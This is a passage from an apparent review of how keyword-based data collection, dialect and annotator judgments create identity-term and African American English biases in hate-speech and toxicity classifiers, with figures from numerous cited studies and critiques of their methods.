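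The definition of misogyny also links the label to words for women. The organisers give "@chiellini you are a bi*ch!" as an example of a tweet that is not misogynous, because it insults a male footballer. The same words count as misogyny when aimed at a woman. A classifier trained on such labels has to use any sign of the target's gender, so words for women would help it even if the organisers had sampled at random. The association is useful in tweets that contain an insult but produces false alarms in those that don't.

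Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini (2019) measured the effect in *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection* by training a classifier on 4,000 AMI tweets, 45% of them misogynous, and testing it on 1,464 template sentences. The templates used synonyms for "woman" that appeared at least three times in the training data. Half were misogynous, such as one saying that a group of women should be killed, and half were harmless, such as one saying they should be protected. The classifier's AUC was 0.72 on the competition's test tweets but 0.63 on the templates. Its false positive rate also varied between synonyms, and the variation shrank when the researchers added harmless tweets containing those words to the training data.

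This test shows that the classifier's output changed with the word used for a woman, even when the rest of the sentence stayed the same. It cannot show whether the classifier would label sentences about men differently, because every term in the test refers to women. The sentences were also short and artificial, and a classifier trained on tweets might do worse on them for that reason alone.

### When the query is a list of slurs

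A slur both names a group and insults it, so searches for slurs create a different pattern. *Hidden behind the obvious* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2022) counts the tweets in three datasets that contain a slur or swear word from two public lists. These words appeared in 99% of the tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected by searching with Hatebase, 32% of Founta and colleagues' tweets, and 15% of OLID's. In Davidson and colleagues' data, slurs about gender were more common than general swearing.

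In the datasets from Davidson and colleagues and from Founta and colleagues, slurs about ethnicity were more typical of tweets labelled hateful, while slurs about gender were more typical of tweets labelled offensive. Davidson and colleagues noticed that their annotators tended to see racism and homophobia as hate speech but sexism as only offensive. A classifier trained on those labels will probably label an attack on a woman as offensive rather than hateful.

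Yin and Zubiaga then trained BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, on each dataset. When trained on Founta and colleagues' data, it often flagged harmless tweets that contained a slur or swear word. It did this much less often when trained on Davidson and colleagues' data, which Yin and Zubiaga attribute to the many harmless tweets with such words in that dataset. However, the share of tweets with a listed word that are harmless is almost the same in both datasets, at 16% for Davidson and colleagues and 17% for Founta and colleagues.

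The two datasets differ more in their tweets without a listed word. Founta and colleagues' data contain 68,051 such tweets, 92% of them harmless, so the presence of a slur separates the classes well. Davidson and colleagues' data contain only 220, so the presence of a slur is almost useless to a model trained on them, and the model has to separate the classes using the rest of the text.

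## African American English in abuse data

A keyword search can also link a label to a group of writers if they use the search terms in everyday speech. Researchers have measured this mainly for African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own vocabulary, sounds and grammar. Many African Americans and some other people use it. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean simply "I saw him yesterday". In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) entered both sentences into Perspective, a toxicity detector from Alphabet's Jigsaw unit, which gave the first a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

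### How a slur lexicon over-samples a dialect

For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues searched Twitter for terms from the Hatebase lexicon and found tweets from 33,458 users. They downloaded those users' 85.4 million past tweets and randomly sampled 25,000 that contained a lexicon term. Both steps favour common words, because people who use a term daily are more likely to appear in the search and also have more matching tweets to sample. A common term could therefore fill most of the sample, whereas the organisers of the emotion competition had limited the number of tweets per query term.

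Some terms in the Hatebase lexicon are everyday words in AAE, and people use them far more often than the other terms. The main example is the n-word spelled with a final "-a", which many African Americans use casually, while the "-er" spelling is generally a racist epithet. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the "-a" spelling in about 2.25% of 1.1 million tweets by people who write mostly in AAE, and in about 0.15% of 14.5 million tweets by people who write mostly in English associated with white Americans.

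Based on these figures, a search for the "-a" spelling would retrieve about 24,800 tweets from the AAE writers and 21,800 from the others. The AAE writers posted 7% of the tweets but would account for 53% of the results. A search for the "-er" spelling would retrieve only 616 tweets, 61 of them from the AAE writers. A team that searched for both spellings would collect about 75 tweets with the everyday "-a" word for each tweet with the "-er" epithet.

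Other Hatebase terms, such as "Charlie", "bird" and "yankees", bring in unrelated harmless tweets. Sap and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the 2017 data treated these words as signs that a tweet was not hateful. The harmless class therefore includes tweets about birds and baseball. Every tweet had to contain a lexicon term, so the data exclude ordinary AAE conversation that contains none.

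### Five datasets compared

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a separate classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. Four came from teams already mentioned: Waseem and Hovy, Davidson and colleagues, Founta and colleagues, and Golbeck and colleagues. Golbeck's team had collected tweets using ten keywords and phrases and labelled each tweet as harassment or not. The fifth dataset was Waseem's 2016 follow-up, which activists had labelled. Each classifier was a logistic regression on sequences of one to three words. The researchers avoided pretrained embeddings because these could have introduced their own bias.

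Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber identified AAE using a language model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had built in 2016 by matching US tweets with known locations to census figures for the surrounding neighbourhoods. The model learned which words are associated with Black, white, Hispanic and Asian populations, and it estimates what proportion of a tweet's language comes from each. Davidson and colleagues kept users whose tweets averaged at least 80% for the Black or the white category. They called the tweets "black-aligned" and "white-aligned" because a person's language does not establish their race.

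They then drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group, ran the classifiers on them and averaged the share of tweets assigned to each class. A ratio above 1 means a classifier assigned black-aligned tweets to the class more often. The last two columns give the ratios from a second experiment, which used only tweets containing a particular word.

| Training data | Class | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio, all tweets | Ratio, n-word with "-a" | Ratio, "bitch" |
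|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| Waseem | Racism | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| Waseem | Racism and sexism | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
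| Davidson and colleagues | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.65 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Golbeck and colleagues | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Founta and colleagues | Hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.81 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
| Founta and colleagues | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.24 | 1.30 | 0.96 |
| Founta and colleagues | Spam | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Over all tweets, nine of the eleven classes had a significantly higher rate for black-aligned tweets, and one, Waseem and Hovy's racism class, had a significantly lower rate. The training examples for that class were mostly anti-Muslim, and the classifier rarely assigned it to tweets in either group. The significance tests add little, because they treat each of the 1,000 resamples as a separate observation, which makes almost any difference significant. But the smaller group had more than a million tweets, so chance cannot plausibly explain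 ratios of 2 or more.

The largest ratios come from the 2017 Hatebase data, even though AAE tweets in those data were slightly less likely than others to carry the hate label (Sap and colleagues measured a correlation of −0.06). Both results are possible because every training tweet contains a lexicon term. AAE tweets with such a term are often casual, and annotators tended to label them offensive instead of hateful. But AAE tweets in general contain these terms much more often than other tweets do, so a classifier that relies on the terms will flag more AAE tweets.

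### Holding a keyword fixed

The second experiment tests whether the gap arises only because the two groups use certain words at different rates. If so, the classifiers should flag black-aligned and white-aligned tweets at similar rates when all the tweets contain the same word. For the n-word, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber expected the classifiers to flag white-aligned tweets more often, because the word is more likely to be an insult in those tweets.

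Both classifiers labelled white-aligned tweets with the n-word as hate speech slightly more often than black-aligned ones. The classifier trained on the 2017 data gave that label to 64.5% of the white-aligned tweets and 57.8% of the black-aligned ones. The classifier trained on Founta and colleagues' data gave it to 93.0% and 91.2%. Both still labelled most of the black-aligned tweets as hate speech, although African Americans typically use this spelling of the word innocuously. The first classifier was also 1.20 times as likely to label black-aligned tweets offensive as white-aligned ones, and the second was 1.30 times as likely to label them abusive.

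For "bitch", most ratios were close to 1, but the classifier trained on Founta and colleagues' data labelled 7.4% of the black-aligned tweets hateful, compared with 2.7% of the white-aligned ones. Rates for rare classes in this experiment are not exact. That classifier's rates for hate, abuse and spam in black-aligned tweets with "bitch" add up to an impossible 100.9%. The researchers may have left out samples in which a class did not occur, which would raise the smaller rates most and pull the ratios towards 1.

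We can use the figures from both experiments to estimate how much of the overall gap these two words account for. In the 2017 data, the classifier's hate rates differ by 3.0 percentage points. Tweets with the n-word contribute 2.25% × 57.8%, or 1.3 points, to the black-aligned rate, and 0.15% × 64.5%, or 0.1 points, to the white-aligned rate. The word accounts for 1.2 of the 3.0 points, or two fifths. Its share of the hate gap is about the same in Founta and colleagues' data. The two words together account for at most a fifth of the gap in the offensive class and at most an eighth in the abusive class.

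Other swear words probably explain part of the rest. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber also expect that the classifiers penalise harmless features of AAE, but they did not examine which words most affected the predictions. Sap and colleagues tested how single words affected the correlation between AAE and the labels by removing all tweets that contained a given word and measuring the correlation again. In Founta and colleagues' data, removing tweets that contained the n-word with "-a" cut the correlation between AAE and the hateful label from 0.14 to 0.05. The correlation with the abusive label rose from 0.36 to 0.38, and no other single word made much difference to either correlation.

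### Whether the dialect model creates the gap

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber acknowledge that they had no true labels for race or abuse. A classifier that made no errors would still flag one group more if that group posted more abuse. They thought this unlikely, and expected more racist language in the white-aligned tweets, but could not check. Their choice of users also left out people who switch between AAE and Standard American English.

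A more serious problem is that the dialect model uses word frequencies. It is more likely to classify someone as an AAE writer if they often write the n-word with "-a", and an abuse classifier is more likely to flag that person's tweets. The method could therefore exaggerate the gap by selecting the AAE group partly for words that make tweets more likely to be flagged.

Sap and colleagues also used 5.4 million tweets from survey participants who had stated their own race, including 374 African Americans and 3,184 white people. They trained neural networks on two of the datasets and averaged the probability that each network gave to the offensive or abusive class. For the offensive class in the 2017 data, the average was 20.0% for tweets by African American participants and 13.5% for tweets by white participants, a ratio of 1.5. When they grouped tweets by the dialect model instead, the averages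 were 38.7% and 18.5%, a ratio of 2.1. Both ratios were almost the same for the abusive class in Founta and colleagues' data.

Circular grouping cannot explain the ratio of 1.5, because the participants' answers did not depend on their tweets. It may explain some of the difference between 1.5 and 2.1. Another possible reason for the difference is that many African Americans write on Twitter partly or entirely in other kinds of English, which would make the gap smaller in a comparison by race than in a comparison by dialect.

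Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias*, also grouped users without using the text of their tweets. They used a face-analysis service, Face++, to estimate each user's age, gender and race from the profile photo, and took the country from the profile's location. In a check on 50 users per language, Face++ agreed with human annotators on 83% of ages, 88% of races and 94% of genders. The English part of the corpus has 83,077 tweets from the two Waseem datasets and Founta and colleagues' data.

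A logistic regression on the English tweets had an FPED of 0.056 for race, meaning that its false positive rates for white and non-white authors differed by 5.6 percentage points. The gap was the same size for gender, 5.3 points for country, and 10.4 points for age. Huang and colleagues do not report which group had the higher rate. A BERT model had much smaller gaps, but it was barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.58. In Spanish and Portuguese, the classifiers' performance differed most by country. In Polish and Italian, it differed most by age and gender, although the Polish tweets came from only 86 users.

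These numbers do not measure dialect bias directly. The non-white group combines Black, Asian and Latino authors, and a photo doesn't show whether someone writes in AAE. Huang and colleagues also report that the n-word was more typical of white authors than of others, which they present as the opposite of the earlier finding. But they ranked words by mutual information, which measures how well a word separates two groups, not which group uses it more. Their list for non-white authors includes "freebsd", an operating system, so a few accounts or topics may have shaped it. The result is a good reason to test other ways of grouping authors, but it doesn't overturn the comparison based on self-reported race.

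### What the annotators add

Davidson and colleagues had at least three crowdworkers label each tweet. They knew that some African Americans use the n-word casually, and told the crowdworkers that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. This instruction kept many casual uses out of the hate class, but most of them went into the offensive class, which holds about three quarters of the dataset.

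Whether that is an error depends on what "offensive" should mean. Waseem, Thorne and Bingel argued in 2018 that the n-word with "-a" should never be labelled offensive, because it is so common among AAE speakers. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber agree that a platform should not penalise African Americans for the word, but reply that this does not settle what to do when a white user directs it at a Black user. Annotators who see only the text cannot tell the two cases apart. Davidson and colleagues also note that 48% of the crowdworkers who labelled Founta and colleagues' data were in Venezuela, and that nobody had checked how this affected the labels.

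Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators judge AAE differently when told a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race. They took 1,351 tweets from the 2017 data and Founta and colleagues' data, and recruited separate groups of crowdworkers for three conditions. The 110 workers in the control condition saw only the tweet. Another 143 also saw the dialect the model had assigned to it, and 81 saw the author's likely race, which the researchers had inferred from the dialect. In each condition, five workers judged whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

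| Answers about AAE tweets | Control | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone: yes | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to anyone: maybe | 25.1% | 22.7% | 28.4% |
| Offensive to anyone: no | 32.3% | 44.1% | 41.4% |
| Offensive to the worker: yes | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

The average rating for "offensive to anyone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both treatment conditions, with "yes" counted as 1 and "maybe" as 0.5. The average for "offensive to the worker" fell significantly, from 0.33 to 0.25, only when workers saw the likely race.

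Besides learning a fact about the writer, workers read in the instructions that certain words, including the n-word with "-a", are usually less toxic when a member of a minority uses them. The race condition also included examples with the answers filled in. Some workers may have changed their labels to follow this guidance, or to avoid appearing prejudiced, without understanding the tweet any differently. About three quarters of the workers were white. The experiment therefore shows that instructions can change the labels substantially, but not how much of the original labelling came from misunderstanding AAE. Comparing the labels with those of AAE speakers would test this directly.

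Expert annotators are another possible remedy. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Waseem had two groups label tweets from Waseem and Hovy's search: feminist and anti-racism activists, and amateur crowdworkers. The amateurs were more likely than the activists to label a tweet as hate speech. But when Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a classifier on the activists' labels, it classified black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones, a slightly higher ratio than when they used Waseem and Hovy's own labels. They conclude that activists may have biases similar to those of other annotators.

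The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the activists labelled tweets that the same 17 query terms had retrieved. If the search had already associated features of AAE with sexism, accurate labels could have preserved the association. The classifier trained on the activists' labels also assigned the sexism label much less often. Its gap between the groups was 1.1 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's labels, so it would have wrongly affected fewer AAE writers despite its higher ratio.

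Annotators' attitudes matter too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on moderation, describes a 2022 study in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. An annotator's race alone predicts less. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (Ostrowicki and Plisiecki, 2026) analysed 44,813 ratings of comments about people of colour. White annotators gave slightly higher hate scores on average, and differences in how the two groups responded to the wording explained only 1.9% of the variation that remained after accounting for what they shared. The comments were not necessarily in AAE, so the difference could be larger for AAE.

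### Separating the sample from the labels

Unlike the search in the earlier worked example, which missed harmless posts about a group, the Hatebase search retrieved many tweets that AAE speakers might consider harmless, so the labels have more influence here. If annotators had labelled every casual use of the n-word as harmless, over-sampling AAE would have given the classifier thousands of harmless examples of the word.

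Better labels would not add the tweets that the search missed, and almost 98% of the black-aligned tweets in Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber's data do not contain the n-word. In the Hatebase results, words such as "finna" ("about to") appear only in tweets that also contain a lexicon term. If annotators label most of those tweets offensive, a classifier trained on them can learn a positive weight for "finna" in the offensive class as well.

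Sap and colleagues correlated Perspective's toxicity scores with AAE or with African American authorship in four collections of tweets. The correlation was 0.31 in the 2017 data and 0.45 in Founta and colleagues' data, but only 0.06 in tweets that Blodgett and colleagues had gathered without looking for abuse and 0.04 in the survey participants' tweets. Perspective scored all four collections the same way, so the difference must come from the tweets and how the researchers grouped them. Some of the drop is arithmetical, because correlations shrink when AAE and toxicity are both rare. Even so, it suggests that AAE and toxic-looking text are much more strongly associated in the abuse datasets than in ordinary tweets.

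The crowdworker experiment instead kept the tweets the same and changed the labels. Telling workers the dialect lowered the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets from 42.5% to 33.1%, a large effect that reduces the odds of a "yes" by about a third. The two comparisons use different measures, so they do not show which stage contributes more.

The classifiers also flagged AAE tweets that annotators had judged acceptable. When annotators had not labelled a tweet offensive, Sap and colleagues' network trained on the 2017 data still did so for 46.3% of AAE tweets and 9.0% of white-aligned ones. In Founta and colleagues' data, the corresponding rates for the abusive class were 26.0% and 4.5%. AAE tweets that annotators had wrongly labelled offensive or abusive do not count as false positives in this test, because the classifier's output matches their label, so the network had generalised from other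 AAE tweets to ones that people had judged acceptable. The network trained on Founta and colleagues' data also classified as normal 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets labelled abusive, hateful or spam, against 4.2% for AAE.

Founta and colleagues' sample is mostly random, but it does not separate the effect of labelling from that of a query, because its boosted part came from a search that used Hatebase. The version that Sap and colleagues used has about 100,000 tweets, 20,000 more than the original paper describes. In that version, 32% of the tweets are abusive or hateful, while those labels made up 18.5% of the judgments in the original. The added tweets were therefore probably not random.

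### Word choice and grammar

In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tried to find which features of AAE lead classifiers to flag it. They trained one BERT model on the 2017 data and another on the part of Founta and colleagues' data that was still available. They then ran both on 50,000 tweets that the dialect model scored as at least 90% likely to be AAE. The first model labeled 28.5% of these tweets offensive, and the second labeled 19.9% abusive and 5.4% hateful.

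They then replaced each swear word in about 6,000 of the tweets with a milder word of similar meaning, for example "ass" with "butt".

| Model and class | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 data, offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| 2017 data, hate | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta and colleagues' data, abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta and colleagues' data, hate | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Swear words affect how the models classify tweets, especially for the hate class in Founta and colleagues' data. But the first model still labeled 64% of the reworded tweets offensive, more than twice the rate for all the AAE tweets. Imperfect rewording may explain some of these labels, since only 78% of a sample of 50 reworded tweets had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. The reworded tweet "Brittany dry butt" stayed in the offensive and abusive classes, perhaps because it still reads as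 an insult.

Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. They confirmed that removing swear words lowers the rates, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the list of replacements. They could not reproduce the original list exactly because Harris and colleagues had not published their code.

Harris and colleagues compiled a list of phrases in four grammatical categories, such as the habitual "be" in "I be at the office by 7:30". The models flagged tweets in each category at rates close to the rate for all the AAE tweets. The first model classified 27.9% of the 1,211 tweets with the habitual "be" or similar forms as offensive, against 28.5% overall. Harris and colleagues conclude that each of these features has little impact on its own.

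That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. All 50,000 tweets were in AAE, so the test compares AAE sentences containing certain phrases with AAE sentences in general, many of which have other features of the dialect. A better test would rewrite each sentence in Standard American English and keep its swear words. Harris and colleagues propose such a comparison for future work. They also did not run any white-aligned tweets through the models, so they could not measure how much of the gap between the dialects disappears when the swear words are removed.

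### Measurements since 2025

Researchers have continued to find differences by dialect in systems not trained on these Twitter datasets. Most of the newer studies measure only the systems' output, so they cannot trace a difference back to a data-collection query.

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used open model trained on comments from the Jigsaw toxicity competition. The model gave 10,000 AAE tweets an average toxicity score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for 10,000 tweets in Standard American English. Its average identity hate score was almost nine times as high for the AAE tweets. The model's training comments did not come from a Hatebase search of Twitter, so a gap can appear without such a search. But Ghimire used the dialect model to choose the tweets and did not check them for abuse or match the two sets by content, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

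In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) labelled their data more carefully. They selected 875 tweets from Los Angeles, half with many features of AAE, and labelled that half using only the judgments of African American AAE speakers. SpanEmo, a popular BERT-based emotion model, detected anger in 60% of the AAE tweets that had none, compared with 25% of the non-angry tweets in the other half. GPT models also had false positive rates more than twice as high on AAE as on the other tweets. Profanity typical of AAE affected the models and the annotators from outside the community more than it affected the AAE speakers. The reference labels came from only three people for the AAE half and from all the annotators for the other half, so some of the gap in error rates could reflect the difference between the panels.

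Reclaimed slurs still cause errors in commercial and general-purpose systems. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries and found that they flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too much harmless content about Black people. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for certain groups. When the researchers used the same sentences for every group, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Without matched sentences, they would have mistaken much of the model's difficulty with reclaimed slurs for a general bias against mentions of Black people.

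Filters for image generators also differ widely in how they treat AAE. *Not Safe for All* (2026) found that PromptGuard blocked 43.6% of harmless AAE prompts, 23.4 percentage points more than in Standard American English, while SLD blocked 0.6%, slightly less than in Standard American English. Adding a comparable number of typing errors to standard prompts did not reproduce the overall pattern, so unfamiliar spelling alone does not explain it.

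A dialect gap can also arise in models that aren't built to detect abuse. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during training so that it learns to produce the ones people prefer. The models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on AAE texts and frequently scored them lower than matching texts in the English associated with white Americans.

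## Whether the query is the cause

An identity term can be associated with a label in a keyword-collected dataset for reasons other than the query. The emotion baseline had no randomly sampled control, and the datasets that Park and colleagues and Wiegand and colleagues compared differed in their labels and definitions as well as their collection methods. Random sampling also does not reliably prevent bias. Of the five classifiers that Davidson and colleagues tested for racial bias, the one trained on Founta and colleagues' mostly randomly sampled tweets had the second-largest gaps.

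### Five explanations

In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) list three possible origins of such a bias: the people who use the platform, the people who label the comments, and the way developers choose comments to label. It helps to split the first into general language use and the habits of one platform, and to add chance as another possible origin.

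| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The query | The tie is weaker in a random sample from the same platform, and another query ties other words to the label |
| Real patterns of use | Random samples with careful labels show the tie on most platforms |
| The choice of platform | Random samples from different platforms show different ties, even with the same annotators |
| The annotators | The tie changes when other people label the same posts |
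| Small samples | The tie varies or reverses from one sample to the next, mainly for rare words |

All five causes can operate at once. A search for insults can strengthen a demographic association that already exists on the platform, and annotators can then add to it. The query's contribution is how much stronger the association is in the queried dataset than in a random sample from the same platform.

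### Wikipedia comments collected without keywords

Zhang and colleagues found that 57.4% of comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. This is the best-known figure in the debate, but it comes from a dataset that was not collected by keyword. The dataset, from Dixon, Li and colleagues' *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), contains comments from Wikipedia editors' discussion pages.

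To build the original collection, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (*Ex Machina*, 2016) drew 37,611 comments at random from 63 million written between 2004 and 2015, and found that 0.9% were personal attacks. They then added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five from around the time of each block, and 16.9% of these were attacks. This is boosted random sampling, but the boost depends on who wrote a comment, not on the words in it.

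Dixon and colleagues compared how often identity terms appear in toxic comments and in all comments. The last column of the table gives rough counts based on their 127,820 training comments.

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Ratio | Comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 6.0 | 640 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5.0 | 77 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4.0 | 260 |
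| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 2.5 | 51 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2.0 | 130 |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 2.0 | 26 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 1.3 | 890 |
| islam | 0.10% | 0.08% | 1.3 | 100 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 | 770 |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1.0 | 64 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.9 | 130 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 | 38 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3 | 38 |

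The logarithm of the ratio is the term's PMI with toxicity. Chance could explain some of the rows. About five of the 26 comments with "transgender" are toxic, where two or three would be expected if the word were unrelated to toxicity. About one of the 38 with "bisexual" is toxic, and a count that low would occur by chance about one time in nine. The result for "gay" is too strong to be chance, with a z of about 48 on the significance test described earlier. Several comments may come from the same blocked user, which would inflate z, but no plausible adjustment would remove an effect of that size.

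Dixon and colleagues point out another way that small samples matter. Their neural network could in principle learn when "gay" is an insult and when it is not, but with too few examples, nothing in training forces it to. When they added 4,620 harmless passages containing the worst-affected terms, the FPED fell by 29%, but when they added the same number of random passages, it rose by 5%.

Annotator error is unlikely to explain most of the 57.4% figure. Suppose only 9.6% of the comments with "gay" were really toxic and the crowdworkers caught them all. They would also have had to label 53% of the harmless comments toxic to reach 57.4%. About ten people judged each comment and the majority decided, so most of the people judging each of those mislabeled comments would have had to make the same mistake.

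Sampling comments from blocked users is harder to rule out as the cause. It raises the share of toxic comments, and could raise it more for "gay" than for other words if people who use the word as an insult are especially likely to get blocked. But to explain the whole difference, the sampling would have to favour toxic over harmless comments about 13 times as strongly among comments with "gay" as among comments in general. If it favoured toxic comments equally strongly in both groups, and 1% of all Wikipedia comments were toxic, about 11% of Wikipedia comments with "gay" would be toxic. Measuring the toxic share among the 37,611 random comments would test this directly, since perhaps 200 of them contain the word, but Dixon and colleagues do not report those comments separately.

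A strong tie between an identity term and abuse can therefore arise without keyword polling, so polling doesn't explain all such ties. This doesn't show how much polling contributes in a dataset like Waseem and Hovy's, where the 17 query terms determined which tweets about women and Muslims the researchers saw.

### Two other platforms

Borkan and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 1.8 million comments from forums that used the Civil Comments system. They asked crowdworkers which groups each comment mentioned, so the counts do not depend on particular words. Of the comments that mentioned homosexuality, 28.4% were toxic, against 8.0% of all comments. Their odds of being toxic were about 4.6 times those of all comments, compared with 13 times for the word "gay" on Wikipedia.

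The smaller ratio could reflect the platform or the method of counting, since "gay" used as a general insult might not count as a mention of gay people. Comments that mentioned heterosexuality were toxic almost as often, at 22.8%, which suggests that arguments about sexual orientation attract toxicity whichever group they mention. The comparison is also flawed because the workers judged identity in only 450,000 comments, some of which Borkan and colleagues had preselected with models, while the 8.0% covers the full dataset.

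A purely random sample can also produce the bias. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) uses 27,655 random posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. In the training portion, 2,027 of 24,353 posts (8.3%) are hateful. According to *Reproducibility Report* (2021), which re-examined the work, classifiers trained on these posts were too sensitive to words such as "Jews", "black" and "gay". The sampling used no query or boost, so the association between these words and the hateful label must come from how people write on Gab, how annotators read the posts, or both. Choosing Gab had much the same effect as a query for hate, because people there often mention these groups to attack them.

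### What Wikipedia editors talk about

Data from a platform can also lack harmless posts about a group. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020) used a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they share, to sort the Wikipedia comments. Eleven of the 20 topics concerned matters such as deleting articles, citing sources and blocking vandals. These topics made up 54% of the comments but only 18% of the toxic ones.

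Seven other topics consisted of profanity or of words linked to groups that people often attack. They contained 18% of the harmless Wikipedia comments, compared with 28% of the harmless tweets in Founta and colleagues' data. In one small topic, which mixed football, television stations and the word "gay", that word appeared in 67% of the offensive comments. Editors discussing a citation rarely have a reason to mention that someone is gay, so few harmless comments mention it. A keyword search can cause the same shortage, but here the purpose of the website caused it.

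Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko then trained BERT on the Wikipedia comments and tested it on tweets. It recognised 94% of the abusive tweets and 62% of the hateful ones in Founta and colleagues' dataset, but only 35% of the racist tweets and 26% of the sexist ones in Waseem and Hovy's. Part of that drop is due to differing definitions, since a sexist remark can be too polite to count as toxic.

The researchers varied one property of the training data at a time to separate the other causes. Raising the share of harmless comments made the classifier flag less text, both abusive and normal. Tripling the training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments, with the classes kept equal, changed almost nothing. A classifier trained only on the Wikipedia-specific topics flagged many more normal tweets, probably because all the harmless text in its training data was about editing. Removing the harmless comments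 on those topics from the full training set improved accuracy on all five kinds of tweet, for example from 62% to 67% on hateful tweets and from 96% to 97% on normal ones.

These results support the platform explanation more than the small-sample explanation, at least for overall accuracy. They are less informative about identity terms. If "gay" appears in 0.5% of comments, a training set of 10,000 comments has about 50 that contain it. Tripling that number could improve how a classifier treats the word without visibly changing overall accuracy. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko did not measure the weights of individual words.

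### Two sampling methods on one source

Surveys often sort datasets by collection method. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), for instance, distinguishes keyword search, random sampling and a mix of the two. But comparisons between such groups also reflect differences in platform and annotators. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, avoided this problem by applying two sampling methods to the same source.

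They used two large collections: 312,737 Wikipedia comments, which include the ones described above, and the Civil Comments data. They drew random subsets of 20,000 posts from each collection, along with topic subsets of 20,000 posts containing words such as "immigration", "muslim" or "feminism". They also drew posts containing "Trump" from Civil Comments. They trained a support vector machine on each subset, tested it on held-out posts from the same subset, and averaged the results over three subsets of each kind. They also counted how many posts contained at least one of 151 words that native speakers had judged abusive.

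| Source | Sample | Abusive posts | F1, abusive class | Abusive posts with a listed word | Harmless posts with a listed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Random | 9.5% | 65.6 | 64.0% | 14.8% |
| Wikipedia | Topic words | 6.2% | 52.0 | 65.2% | 25.3% |
| Civil Comments | Random | 8.1% | 33.7 | 31.7% | 15.4% |
| Civil Comments | Topic words | 9.3% | 28.9 | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| Civil Comments | "Trump" | 13.6% | 38.9 | 39.4% | 19.9% |

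Changing the source of the random samples moved the F1 score by 32 points, while changing the sampling method moved it by 14 points on Wikipedia and five on Civil Comments. Razo and Kübler conclude that the source matters more than the method, and the figures support this, although changing the source also changed the annotators and the rule for calling a post abusive. They also put the effect of the method at about 1%, which does not fit their results for the abusive class. The choice of query mattered more than whether a query or a random sample was used. Replacing the broad list with "Trump" raised the score by ten points, twice the gap between the broad list and random sampling on the same source.

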